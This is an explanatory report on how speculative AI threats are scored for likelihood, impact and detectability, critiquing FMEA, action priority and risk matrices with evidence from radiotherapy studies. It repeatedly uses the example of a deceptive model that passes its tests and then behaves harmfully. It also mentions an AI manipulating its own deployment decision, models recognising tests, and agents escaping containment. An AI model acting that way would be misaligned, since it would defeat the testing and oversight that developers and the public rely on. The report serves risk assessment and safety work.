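# Scoring the Likelihood, Impact and Detectability of Speculative AI Threats

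## What it means to score a threat that has not happened

Threat scoring places dangers on graded scales so that people can compare them and decide which to deal with first. Engineers score the ways a machine can fail, governments score floods and pandemics, and security teams score software flaws. Researchers, AI companies and public bodies now score threats from artificial intelligence too. Many of these threats are speculative, meaning that AI has never caused the harm, or never at the scale described. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, surveyed experts in the public and private sectors to classify the impact and likelihood of advanced AI. Other schemes add a scale for how hard the threat would be to notice. "Threat gradient" is an informal label for a set of grades like this. No standard defines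 it, so the meaning of a threat-gradient score depends entirely on the definition its maker provides with it.

A score for a threat that has not happened often means very little. For example, a rater might informally score the threat of an AI system that behaves well while its developers test it and harmfully once people use it. On scales from 1 to 10, the rater gives it a likelihood of 2, an impact of 10 and a detectability of 9. On most such scales, a higher detectability number means the threat is harder to detect. The 2 could mean a 2% chance, a 20% chance, the second-lowest of ten categories, or just "less likely than most things on my list". The 10 could mean a thousand deaths or human extinction. It is also unclear from the 9 who is trying to detect the threat and what tools they have.

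Verbal grades are no better than numbers. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) grade nearly the same threat as a worked example. They call it deceptive alignment and trace it to training that rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. They rate its severity "catastrophic", its occurrence "low but non-zero" and its detection "extremely low". "Low but non-zero" could mean one chance in a million or one in twenty.

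### What each number refers to

Likelihood is the chance that a defined event happens within a stated period, so the rater has to define the event first. "Behaves harmfully in use" covers a customer-service bot that passes its tests and then misquotes the refund policy, a common fault. It also covers a system that conceals what it is doing and kills a great many people. For the bot, a likelihood of 2 is much too low and an impact of 10 is much too high. The card makes sense only if both scores are for the same event, and a rater can easily score the likelihood of a mild version and the impact of the worst one.

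The British government guards against this slip. For each entry in its National Risk Register, the public list of dangers facing the country, officials set a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* then defines likelihood as the percentage chance that this scenario occurs at least once in the assessment period.

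The length of that period can change a threat's likelihood score. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials look two years ahead for malicious risks, which can change quickly, and five years ahead for the rest. A likelihood score of 2 in the register means a chance of 0.2% to 1%, and a 3 means 1% to 5%. A threat with a steady 0.4% chance of occurring each year would score 2 over two years, when its total chance is about 0.8%, but 3 over five years, when it is about 2%. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* also ties likelihood to a specific time frame, such as "the next six months" or "the next year".

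The scores also depend on the population of systems, meaning how many there are and who controls them. Suppose any one AI system has a 0.1% chance of failing in this way during a year, and a thousand companies each run one. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one system fails is 63%. But the systems may all be copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, and in the extreme case they all fail together or not at all. The chance of any failure then stays at 0.1%, but the harm is a thousand times that of one failure. The same facts about one system can therefore support either a high likelihood and modest impact or a tiny likelihood and enormous impact, depending on whether the failures are independent.

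Raters must also say which safeguards they assume. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 24 AI risks, judged severity from late 2025 to late 2030 under "business as usual", meaning that organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no further AI-specific protections. A rater who expects new laws in 2028 could give a lower number without disagreeing about the technology. NIST sensibly allows assessors to take existing security controls into account when they estimate likelihood, including controls that detect an attack and limit its damage. But a rater who does this and then adds a separate detectability score counts the same monitoring twice.

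Impact is the size of the harm if the event happens. Whoever writes the scale decides what kinds of harm count, and to whom. The UK register covers seven dimensions, from human welfare and the economy to international order, and the score depends mainly on the most severe consequences. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), judges score hypothetical AI harms separately for severity, the intensity of the harm, and magnitude, the number of people it could affect. A single impact score merges these, so a 10 might mean a dreadful harm to a few people or a moderate harm to nearly everyone. The top score on any scale also has no upper limit, so anything worse than a 10 is still scored as a 10.

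Detectability is the chance of noticing the failure or attack in time to act, and it depends on the instruments used. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats it as a rate, r(y), which is how often a given set of tests will reveal that an AI system can reach a level of danger y, leaving aside any tests for greater danger. The rate varies with both the set of tests and the level of danger, so a single score such as 9 can't show how detectability changes from one level to another.

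The 9 is even odder for the threat on the card, because the rater defined that threat as a system that behaves well under test, so the tests miss it. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that detection is extremely low "by definition". The score repeats part of the threat's description, and nobody measured anything to get it. The rater can only estimate whether some other method, such as monitoring the system in use, would catch the threat.

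A high detectability score also makes the likelihood score less certain. If a threat scores 9 for detectability, failing to find it is little evidence that it is absent. Suppose a rater gives a 2% chance that a particular model has the hidden flaw, and a round of tests that raises no false alarms then finds nothing. The chance falls to 0.2% if the tests would catch a real flaw nine times in ten, but only to 1.8% if they would catch it one time in ten.

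A usable version of the card would be longer. With invented figures, it might read, "Between January 2027 and December 2031, if safeguards stay as they are at the start, there is a 0.1% to 3% chance that an AI model that passed its developer's tests will cause at least a thousand deaths worldwide. Monitoring during use would reveal the problem beforehand in 10% to 40% of cases." Every figure may be wrong, but two people who disagree about the estimate would be disagreeing about the same thing.

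### Ranks, quantities and ranges

Another advantage of the invented sentence over the card is that its numbers are quantities. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing what they represent. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, records only an order. Its grades 1, 2, 3 could be relabeled 1, 20, 21 and nothing would be lost, because the order stays the same. A ratio scale, such as length or a count, has a true zero and meaningful proportions, as do probabilities, so 200 deaths are twice 100 deaths.

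Scores from 1 to 10 normally indicate only order. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval*, gives the familiar example of a questionnaire, where nobody knows whether the distance from "strongly agree" to "agree" equals the distance from "agree" to "neutral". For the UK register, officials publish the probability range behind each likelihood score. A 2 means 0.2% to 1% and a 4 means 5% to 25%, so doubling the score from 2 to 4 multiplies the probability by twenty-five.

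Because the scores are ordinal, averaging them can give a ranking that depends on the choice of labels. If two raters both give threat A a 5, while one gives threat B a 2 and the other gives it a 9, B has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. If the 9 is relabelled as a 7, the order of the three grades stays the same, but B's average drops to 4.5 and A ranks higher. Stevens accepted that averages of ordinal scores often lead to fruitful results and thought a ban would do no good, but he warned that they are in error to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal. For speculative threats, nobody knows how unequal the steps are. Multiplying scores requires even stronger assumptions than averaging them. A 2% chance of 1,000 deaths gives 20 expected deaths, but the product that failure mode and effects analysis would take from the card, 2 × 10 × 9, gives 180 with no unit.

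NIST's *Measurements for Information Security* (2020) describes semi-quantitative assessments as using "bins, scales, or representative numbers" whose values and meanings do not carry over to other contexts. The IADC Lexicon's entry *Semi-quantitative Risk Assessment Methodology*, which repeats a definition from the US Department of Homeland Security, adds that the numerical results of one such method cannot be compared with those of another. A 7 in one company's AI risk table is therefore not comparable to a 7 in another's.

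A point score also doesn't show how sure the rater is. Two people may both write 2%, though one would find anything outside 1% to 3% strange and the other would accept anything from 0.01% to 20%. Ranges show this difference. NIST suggests them for this purpose, along with diagrams that show fuzzy regions instead of points. Wide ranges overlap, which makes threats hard to rank, but when the evidence is thin, the overlap accurately reflects the uncertainty.

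### Agreement and accuracy

Reliability is the degree to which different raters, or the same rater on two occasions, give the same score. If two analysts read the same file on the hidden-flaw threat and one scores it 2 while the other scores it 7, the score is unreliable. NIST distinguishes reproducibility, where different experts get the same result from the same data, from repeatability, where the assessment can be redone later and the results compared. It also warns that experts who draw on their own experience may produce very different results unless each grade has a clear definition or good examples. Writing down the reasons for each grade also helps make scores more reliable.

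Validity is the degree to which a score measures the risk it is meant to measure. Raters can follow their instructions perfectly and still produce invalid scores. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, judges rate how plausible it is that a harm would occur in the United States in 2029. The rubric defines plausibility as likelihood, but judges must also consider whether the scenario is consistent and clearly connects the mechanism to the outcome. Adding detail can make a scenario more coherent, but it can only lower the chance that all of it comes true. A plausibility score may therefore partly measure how well the scenario is written.

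Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of fifty events, and sees five of them happen, is well calibrated. But she gave every event the same probability, so she has not ranked them by likelihood. Calibration alone therefore does not make a scorer useful.

Experts can agree with one another and all be wrong. Suppose five raters each give 10% to the same twenty events, and ten of the events happen. Their reliability is perfect, but all their estimates were too low by a factor of five. Such a shared error is plausible when the raters have read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues. With ordinary events, outcomes eventually expose the error. An unprecedented catastrophe has no series of outcomes to check the estimates against, so the error can go unnoticed for a very long time.

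### False precision

A number has false precision when it implies finer knowledge than the judgement or data behind it can support. The judges in the simulation study must score from 1.0 to 5.0 to one decimal place, which gives them forty-one possible grades for the severity of something that has never happened. Keeping the decimal is reasonable, because rounding each score before averaging throws information away. But it becomes misleading when a reader takes the gap between a 3.7 and a 3.8 for a fact about the world. Touzet and colleagues favour putting numbers on AI risk, but they warn against this quantitative bias, the tendency to give numerical indicators too much weight, especially when they look precise.

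Even a whole-number score can look more exact than it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes an AI developer that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, with sub-scores for factors such as duration, speed of onset and predictability. The reviewers gave the developer 0% on having a precisely defined methodology because they could not tell how it arrived at the score for each component.

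A small difference in a guessed likelihood can also change a decision. *Threat Analysis to Identify Priorities*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, uses the example of an AI that manipulates the human decision to deploy it. The speaker sets a tolerance of less than 1% for this threat, breaks it into the steps that must all occur, and gives each a likelihood, perhaps from a test of the model's capabilities. The speaker concedes that there is "not an exact science to this". If there are four steps, and each has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is 0.8%, which is within the tolerance. At 35% each, the total is 1.5%, which exceeds it, yet few people could justify choosing 30% over 35% for a step that nobody has observed.

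### Why people score anyway

Despite these difficulties, scoring is still useful because time and money are limited, and somebody has to decide what to work on. When it released its guide, NIST (2012) described risk assessment as a way to decide where managers should focus their attention. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes what happens without priorities when people oversee AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The monitoring software flags more problems than reviewers can handle, and they spend as much effort on a minor anomaly as on a critical failure.

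A safety team that refuses to rank threats still ranks them when it assigns staff, for example by putting nine people on cyberattacks and one on deceptive models. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) criticises organisations for relying heavily on subjective scores for likelihood and impact. They do rely on them, but the staffing decision is just as subjective, and it is harder to argue with because nobody has stated the reasons. Critics can at least compare a written estimate with incident records and test results as these come in.

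This argument supports ranking threats, but it does not show that the ranks should be numbers from 1 to 10. A team could instead sort its threats into "now", "this year" and "later". With so few categories, however, many threats end up in the same one, as NIST observes of word-based grades in general, and the team still has to choose among them.

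## Failure mode and effects analysis: three scores multiplied

One way to separate threats in the same category is to score each on several scales and multiply the scores. Engineers do this in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which they first developed for military and industrial use (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026, *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*). The aerospace and car industries use it widely, and hospitals adopted it in the early 1990s. Hospitals have also tested it, so there is some evidence on whether the scores are meaningful.

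A failure mode is one way a step in a process can go wrong, such as a nurse giving a drug to the wrong patient. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) describe the usual procedure in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. A team from several professions picks a risky process and draws it as a flowchart. For each step, the team lists the possible failures with their causes and effects. The members then score each failure, rank them by score, and recommend changes to make the worst ones rarer or easier to catch.

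Each failure gets scores from 1 to 10 for severity (impact), occurrence (likelihood) and detectability. A failure that nobody would notice in time gets a 10 for detectability. Written descriptions explain what the numbers mean, but they vary between scales. For the hospital teams that Shebl and colleagues studied, an occurrence score of 9 meant a failure every three or four days. In Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy, it meant a failure in 2% to 5% of cases.

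The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, or RPN:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detectability

The product ranges from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. There is no agreed threshold for action. Gilmore and Rowbottom found that some published studies dealt with only the top 5% of failures, while others dealt with all of them. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* used a cut-off of 100, partly to keep the list short enough to work through.

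Touzet and colleagues apply the method to deceptive alignment as a worked example. The failing component is the system's alignment mechanism, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. The effect is that the system takes harmful actions nobody asked for, causing economic or physical damage. They grade the threat in words on all three scales and conclude that its "extreme criticality score" justifies significant investment in further study and mitigation.

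But they never calculate a score. Suppose their "catastrophic" severity is a 10, their "low but non-zero" occurrence is 1 to 3, and their "extremely low" detection is a 9 or 10. The RPN is then between 90 and 300. Even 300 is not extreme on a scale of up to 1,000, and 90 is below the radiotherapy team's cut-off of 100. Touzet and colleagues note that criticality is usually a function of severity and probability alone, but if those two scores are multiplied, the result is 10 to 30 out of 100, which is no more extreme. They may well be right that the threat deserves the money, but if so, the reason is its severity, and multiplying by a low occurrence score weakens the case.

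### Two threats that both score 180

The deceptive model from the start of the report has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 2 and a detectability of 9. By comparison, a rater might give AI-written phishing (fraudulent emails that trick people into handing over passwords or money) a severity of 5, an occurrence of 9 and a detectability of 4. All these scores are invented.

| Threat | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN | RPN if occurrence is one point higher | Sum of the three scores |
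|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive model | 10 | 2 | 9 | 180 | 270 | 21 |
| AI-written phishing | 5 | 9 | 4 | 180 | 200 | 18 |

Both threats have an RPN of 180, so they rank as equally urgent. If the rater raises both occurrence scores by one point, the deceptive model's RPN rises to 270 and phishing's only to 200. An extra point on one scale adds the product of the other two scores, which is 90 for the deceptive model and 20 for phishing. Companies can count phishing emails, so the occurrence score for phishing rests on some evidence. The deceptive model's occurrence score is close to a guess, yet a one-point error in it changes the RPN more than four times as much.

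The tie in RPN may also hide a large difference in risk. Suppose that each point on every scale stands for a tenfold increase in the harm, the frequency or the chance of escaping notice. The scores then act as exponents, and multiplying the three quantities means adding their scores, just as 10² × 10³ = 10⁵. The deceptive model comes to 10²¹ in arbitrary units and phishing to 10¹⁸, so the deceptive model would be a thousand times the greater risk.

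Real scales are not that regular. On one traditional occurrence scale, a 2 means one chance in 150,000, a 3 means one in 15,000, a 9 means one in three and a 10 means at least one in two. Going from 2 to 3 therefore multiplies the chance by ten, while going from 9 to 10 multiplies it by about one and a half. On this scale, phishing, scored 9, is 50,000 times as likely as the deceptive model, scored 2. Leaving detection aside, the deceptive model is the greater risk only if it would do more than 50,000 times as much harm. We can't tell from the severity scores of 10 and 5 whether it would, because nobody has said how much harm a point represents.

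*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (Bowles, 2005) makes several objections to the arithmetic, which Shebl and colleagues set out with examples. The thousand possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different RPNs, so 88% of the range from 1 to 1,000 is empty. No RPN is a multiple of 11, for instance. The gaps are also uneven. The four highest values are 1,000, 900, 810 and 800, while the four lowest are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Many combinations share an RPN, with 24 giving 120 and 21 giving 180.

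The RPN is also unevenly sensitive to small changes. A failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 has an RPN of 192, as does one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. Adding one point of severity raises the first to 256 but the second to only 216, so the same change raises the RPN more for the milder failure. Bowles adds that comparing RPNs is generally impossible without some measure of cost to show, for example, how many points of occurrence are worth one point of severity. He calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

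The gaps do little harm by themselves, since 120 levels are enough to rank forty or fifty failures. The ties and the uneven sensitivity are more serious, because they affect which failures a team works on. The RPN should not rank very dangerous failures near the bottom without a good reason, even if, as a defender could argue, nobody treats it as a measurement and it only has to sort failures roughly.

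Gilmore and Rowbottom's team scored the risk that staff call the wrong patient for treatment at 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detectability. The resulting RPN of 40 ranked it 31st out of 36 failures. The top failure had an RPN of 400 but a severity of only 5. It was coaching a patient's breathing when the patient could have breathed freely, which increases the volume of tissue that the radiation treats.

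This ranking makes some sense because staff check each patient's identity in two stages and take images before treatment. If those checks work, the hospital may do more good by improving something else. But someone could take the low rank as a reason to stop worrying about the checks that produced it. Gilmore and Rowbottom fear that teams relying on the RPN alone will give such catastrophic errors too little emphasis and not revisit them in later assessments.

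They prefer to write the three scores side by side as a code, with severity first. They subtract one from each score so that it fits in a single digit, which gives the "wrong patient" failure the code 911. Only four of the top ten failures by code are also in the top ten by RPN. The code preserves all three judgements, but ranking by it always puts a failure with a severity of 10 above one with a severity of 9, however rare the first is and however common the second.

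### Whether raters agree

In 2009, Shebl and colleagues had two teams from two teaching hospitals in one English National Health Service trust separately analyse the prescribing, administering and monitoring of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, tabulates the results. Each team identified about 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams did not agree on the top five. One team's RPNs added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518. The first team made 26 recommendations and the second 39, with 9 in common.

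Two teams are a tiny sample, and some of the difference may be real, because the two hospitals may have handled the drugs slightly differently. But local practice is unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold difference in total RPN between two lists of about the same length. Two managers who each saw only a different team's list would have spent money on largely different things.

The two teams wrote their own lists of failures, so their results could differ because their lists did. Gilmore and Rowbottom removed that source of disagreement by having one of their seven team members list 34 failures, which the members then scored independently. Scores on at least one scale differed by more than 5 points for 17 of the failures, and by 7 or more for ten. The largest possible difference was 9.

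When the team met to discuss the scores, they found that they had often pictured different events for the same failure. One member was thinking of a severe but unlikely version, while another was thinking of a mild, frequent one. In one case, the failure was an oncologist marking the radiation target incorrectly. The team agreed to score the most severe version, which colleagues would probably notice, and gave it an RPN of 120. Gilmore and Rowbottom later rescored the failure as a subtler error, which was less severe but more common and much harder to spot, and the RPN doubled to 240.

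A team can avoid this by splitting a failure into two, but the results can look odd. The lung team split errors in lining up the patient with the machine at 5 mm. Smaller errors scored 4 × 9 × 7 = 252, and larger ones scored 5 × 3 × 7 = 105. The smaller errors rank higher because they are much more common. That order may be right, but it depends on whether occurrence scores of 9 and 3 fairly reflect the two frequencies. Splitting also lengthens the list. Published analyses of radiosurgery alone range from 86 failures to 409.

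*Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy* (Bright, Foster and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that raters can agree. In the treatment it studied, patients hold their breath while cameras track the surface of the body. A first group of six staff had several training sessions in FMEA, mapped the process and scored 165 combinations of failure, cause and effect. A second group of five from the same clinic had one 30-minute meeting and then scored the same list. The two groups' average RPNs differed significantly for only 5% of the items.

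This looks like excellent agreement, since a test at the usual threshold flags about 5% of items by chance even when there is no difference, but with groups this small the test also misses many real differences. The second group's average RPN was 95, compared with 68 for the first. The first group had considered acting on every failure scored above 92 but dropped the idea because 33 qualified, which was too many. The second group's median was 96, so more than half of its items would have exceeded that cut-off. The two groups may have ranked the failures similarly, but a fixed cut-off would have given them very different amounts of work.

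Bright and colleagues also compared the scores of physicists and radiation therapists, the staff who position patients and run the machines. The two groups differed significantly on 3% of occurrence scores, 19% of severity scores and 44% of detectability scores. The physicists generally thought failures were harder to detect. Bright and colleagues suspect this is because physicists designed many of the clinic's checks and know more about how they work.

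Rangel and colleagues found that detectability was the hardest of the three scores to agree on, even within one profession and after repeated discussion. Nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario scored 63 failures that could affect radiotherapy. They specified exactly which checks the detectability score should assume. They met about once a month during the roughly three-year project to discuss the failures whose scores varied most, and rewrote vague ones as concrete scenarios. This reduced the disagreement.

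Some of the disagreement probably came from real differences between hospitals. The Ontario centres have different equipment, software and routines, so the same failure may be easy to catch in one place and hard in another. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* describes a similar case in whole-body radiotherapy, where a corrupted spreadsheet for calculating treatment times ranked first at one hospital and 15th at another, largely because the second hospital's detectability score was lower by almost a factor of three. The second hospital double-checks its manual calculations and measures the dose in every patient. Raters were supposed to ignore such checks, but they may have counted them anyway.

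Most of this disagreement does not appear in the final table. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, one group's individual RPNs went as high as 320, but the highest after averaging across the raters was 207. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, the team discussed its differences until everyone agreed and did not formally record them. A reader can't tell whether an RPN of 120 came from raters who nearly agreed or from raters whose scores differed widely.

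### Whether the scores match what happens

In their 2012 study, Shebl and colleagues also checked the two antibiotic analyses against the trust's database of incident reports. They found 22 relevant incidents over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Neither team had foreseen the type of failure in the other nine, which were seven missed doses and two prescriptions for the wrong route, such as into a vein instead of by mouth. Missed doses were the most commonly reported failure in the database.

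The scores did not match the reports well either. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to happen again about once a year. The teams' severity scores were mainly between 5 and 7, but every reported incident had caused minor harm or none. Shebl and colleagues sensibly suggest that severity differed because people who report an incident have seen how it turned out, while people who imagine one may assume the worst.

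This is weak evidence against the teams' frequency estimates, because hospital staff report very few of their errors. Shebl and colleagues cite one study in which reporting systems caught about 6% of the harmful events found by a review of patient records, and another in which voluntary reports identified 1% of prescribing errors. If staff report 1% of errors, a failure that appears in the database once in three years would have happened about a hundred times, or nearly three times a month, so the teams' estimate of "at least monthly" could be right.

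The correlation between the teams' scores and the database ratings was 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for probability. Shebl and colleagues report that neither was significant, but 0.77 is a strong correlation, and a real relation can fail a significance test when the sample is tiny. With 13 pairs of scores, though, 0.77 would normally be significant at the 5% level, so either the comparison used fewer pairs or the printed figure is wrong. The teams may have overestimated every frequency and still put the failures in roughly the right order, which is what matters for setting priorities.

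Gilmore and Rowbottom had a somewhat larger sample. Their centre treated 750 lung patients in two years, and staff reported 38 incidents, none of which harmed a patient. The team had not foreseen 13 of them. Nine of the 13 were delays or problems with appointments, and Gilmore and Rowbottom think the scales led the team to overlook these because a delay has no easily measured effect on the patient's treatment. They then added four failures to the list.

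The remaining 25 incidents did not follow the RPN ranking. Five failures accounted for 18 of them, and none of the five ranked higher than ninth. Their RPNs were between 54 and 96, while the top three failures on the list had RPNs of 400, 360 and 320.

The ranking may still be right. The top three failures all had a detectability score of 10, which means that staff expected nobody to notice them. Unnoticed failures don't produce incident reports, so the database would look the same whether they happened often or never. Incident reports are therefore nearly useless for testing the scores of failures rated 10 for detectability, though they can test the scores of failures that people notice.

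Acting on the scores can also create new failures. The clinic that Bright and colleagues studied had inconsistent labels for the images it used to position patients, so it standardized them, using FB for free breathing and BH for breath-hold. These looked so alike that someone loaded the wrong image, and the staff narrowly avoided a treatment error.

Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis: too little for too much?*, conclude that FMEA takes too much time and is neither reliable nor valid as a way to rank failures numerically. Westgard quotes their estimate that a typical analysis takes 96 hours of staff time. They still think it is valuable for people from different professions to map a process together. The evidence supports them on both points, although "lacks validity" is a strong conclusion about the ranking given how thin the incident data are.

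### The car industry's replacement

In 2019 the car industry's American and German trade bodies introduced an alternative to the RPN called action priority. A team scores each failure on the same three scales but looks up the combination in a table instead of multiplying the scores. The table assigns each combination a high, medium or low priority. High means the team must act to reduce the risk, medium means it should, and low means monitoring is enough. The table gives the most weight to severity and the least to detectability.

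A lookup table avoids several of Bowles's objections. The people who write it can decide how to trade severity against occurrence for each combination of scores, without treating the scores as quantities. A table can also separate failures that have the same RPN, but it doesn't always. In the Ontario study, choosing the wrong version of a treatment plan and a collision between parts of the machine both had an RPN of 72, and action priority rated both low, although the first had a severity of 9 and the second was less severe. Under their RPN method, the physicists selected every failure in the top quarter of RPNs, plus any other failure with a severity of 8 or more.

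Rangel and colleagues compared this rule with action priority, counting a failure as selected if its priority was high or medium. The physicists had not agreed on the scores, so the scores were combined in three ways. The number of failures selected, out of 63, was as follows.

| How the nine physicists' scores were combined | RPN rule | Action priority |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each score | 24 | 8 |
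| Highest of each score | 30 | 38 |
| Lowest occurrence, highest severity, average detectability | 30 | 7 |

In the table, action priority selected from 7 to 38 failures depending on how the physicists combined the same scores, while the RPN rule selected 24 to 30. This suggests that action priority was more sensitive to variation in scoring, although Rangel and colleagues conclude that it appeared less sensitive. The RPN rule's steadiness is mostly built in, because the rule always includes the top quarter of the 63 failures, which is about 16 whatever the scores are.

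They used the third way of combining scores for their main analysis, partly because the two methods agreed well there. All seven failures that action priority selected were also on the RPN rule's list. That agreement depends on how the scores are combined. With the highest scores, action priority selected 38 failures and the RPN rule only 30, so at least eight of the 38 were not on the RPN rule's list.

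Giving severity the most weight also does not guarantee that a severe failure gets high priority. In the main analysis, 19 failures had a severity of 8 or 9. Action priority put 16 of them in the low category, including a collision between the machine and a patient. The nine physicists had used the lowest occurrence score any of them gave, and the table treats severe failures as low priority when they are rare enough. This may be reasonable for radiotherapy, but for a speculative AI threat, one optimistic rater could move a catastrophe into the category that needs only monitoring.

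Action priority took the physicists less than half as long as the RPN rule. It also gives a failure the same priority whatever else is on the list, whereas the top quarter changes whenever someone adds or removes a failure. The Ontario list went from 46 failures to 37 and then to 63, and the selection changed with it. A consistent priority would matter to an AI company that adds threats to its list every few months. But the table can't correct the scores that go into it, and the number of failures selected varied so much because the physicists disagreed about those scores.

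### What applies to AI threats

An RPN has the same ties, gaps and uneven sensitivity whether the failure is a misread scan or a deceptive AI. The confusion over which version of a failure to score also applies to AI, where it is probably worse. The lung team had to split "an error in lining up the patient", even though that is already much more specific than "an AI system pursues its own goals".

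The agreement that Bright and colleagues found is harder to transfer to AI threats. Their raters had all used the equipment for at least three years, mostly in the same clinic, and both groups scored the same ready-made list. The professions agreed best on occurrence, and Bright and colleagues suggest this was because all the staff had access to the same information about past errors and discussed it at quarterly meetings. Nobody has a record like that for deceptive models that cause catastrophes, so if a panel of AI researchers agreed on an occurrence score of 2, it might just be because they had read the same papers.

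Even in radiotherapy, new technology made FMEA harder to apply. Bright and colleagues list lack of experience as a weakness of FMEA for a new process, and they began their analysis because of an error that nobody in the clinic had foreseen. By the time they published, a software update had considerably changed several of the steps they had ranked as high priority. AI developers replace models more often than hospitals replace treatment machines, so FMEA scores for AI would go out of date faster.

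Detectability is likely to be the least reliable score for AI as well. The Ontario physicists knew their checks and wrote down which ones to assume, but they still could not agree on the score. People who score a deceptive model have to judge checks that are still under development, against a failure that nobody has seen at full scale. No study here measured how much people would disagree when scoring AI threats, so this is an inference from an easier case. The lung study's problem with unnoticed failures applies to AI more directly. If a deceptive model's 9 for detectability is correct, a clean incident record is very little help in deciding whether its occurrence score should be 2 or 5.

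Some AI threats also differ in kind from most hospital failures because they adapt to defences. A corrupted spreadsheet stays the same when the hospital adds a check, but Touzet and colleagues point out that phishing attackers use what they learn from their first hundred failed attempts in the next one. The occurrence and detectability of phishing therefore depend on each other and on the defences, so a team that improves its filters can't assume that the other scores will stay the same. The same is true of a model that behaves well because it recognises a test.

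FMEA fits everyday AI failures much better, because people can count them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts the method to chatbots, AI agents and groups of agents. It lists twelve failures, including unsupported answers, unsafe actions and AI agents escaping containment during tests. For escapes, it gives possible causes such as reduced safeguards and an unintended route to the internet, warning signs such as traffic across the test boundary, and controls such as a list of permitted destinations and automatic isolation of the system.

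Their table has no severity, occurrence or detectability scores. Elsewhere they multiply quantities instead of scores, estimating risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. A company can estimate the probability if it records how often its systems fail and how much they are used, for example in hours of work or number of tool calls. Pan and colleagues warn that incident stories can't give a rate without a total for usage. They also warn that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, which makes the expected severity hard to estimate from ordinary experience.

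This keeps the part of FMEA that Dean Franklin and colleagues thought worth keeping and leaves out the part that failed their tests. It also leaves out the ranking, so a company with time to deal with only three of the twelve failures would need another way to choose them.

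## Risk matrices and the UK National Risk Register

Many organisations make that choice with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Its designers divide each scale into numbered bands and give every cell a level, such as low, medium or high. Raters put each threat in a cell and read off its level. Some designers set the levels by judgement, while others base them on the product of the two scores. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example in which scores up to 5 are low, scores from 6 to 10 are medium and anything above that is high. A threat with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4 scores 8, which is medium.

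A risk matrix usually leaves out detectability, the score on which the radiotherapy staff agreed least. Governments like matrices because they let readers compare dozens of threats at a glance. The UK National Risk Register is one of the best-documented examples, and its treatment of AI shows which threats a matrix can represent.

### How officials place a risk

The register is the public version of a classified government assessment. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July and contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. The department responsible for each risk scores it, and outside experts challenge the result.

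Officials must first choose a reasonable worst-case scenario to score. Editions before 2023 assumed that a pandemic would be an illness like influenza. After COVID-19, the government began to consider several scenarios. In the 2026 edition's scenario, an unknown pathogen causes illness in up to half the population, and the government gives this an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 4.

As with the lung radiotherapy failures, the scores depend on which version of the event people score. Past pandemics help officials judge which extremes to exclude, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Two departments could therefore pick very different worst cases and put the same threat in different cells of the matrix.

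In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), each boundary between likelihood bands is five times the one below it. The register also matches the scores to a yardstick of standard phrases that intelligence analysts use for probabilities.

| Likelihood score | Chance in the assessment period | Yardstick phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 25% | From "unlikely" to "almost certain" |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | "Highly unlikely" |
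| 3 | 1% to 5% | "Remote chance" |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | "Remote chance" |
| 1 | Below 0.2% | "Remote chance" |

The top band starts as low as 25% because every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely. For malicious risks, officials weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets, then use the analysts' yardstick to turn this into a percentage. But the yardstick has only one phrase for everything below 5%, a range the register divides into scores 1 to 3, so officials can't use it to decide which of those scores an attack should get.

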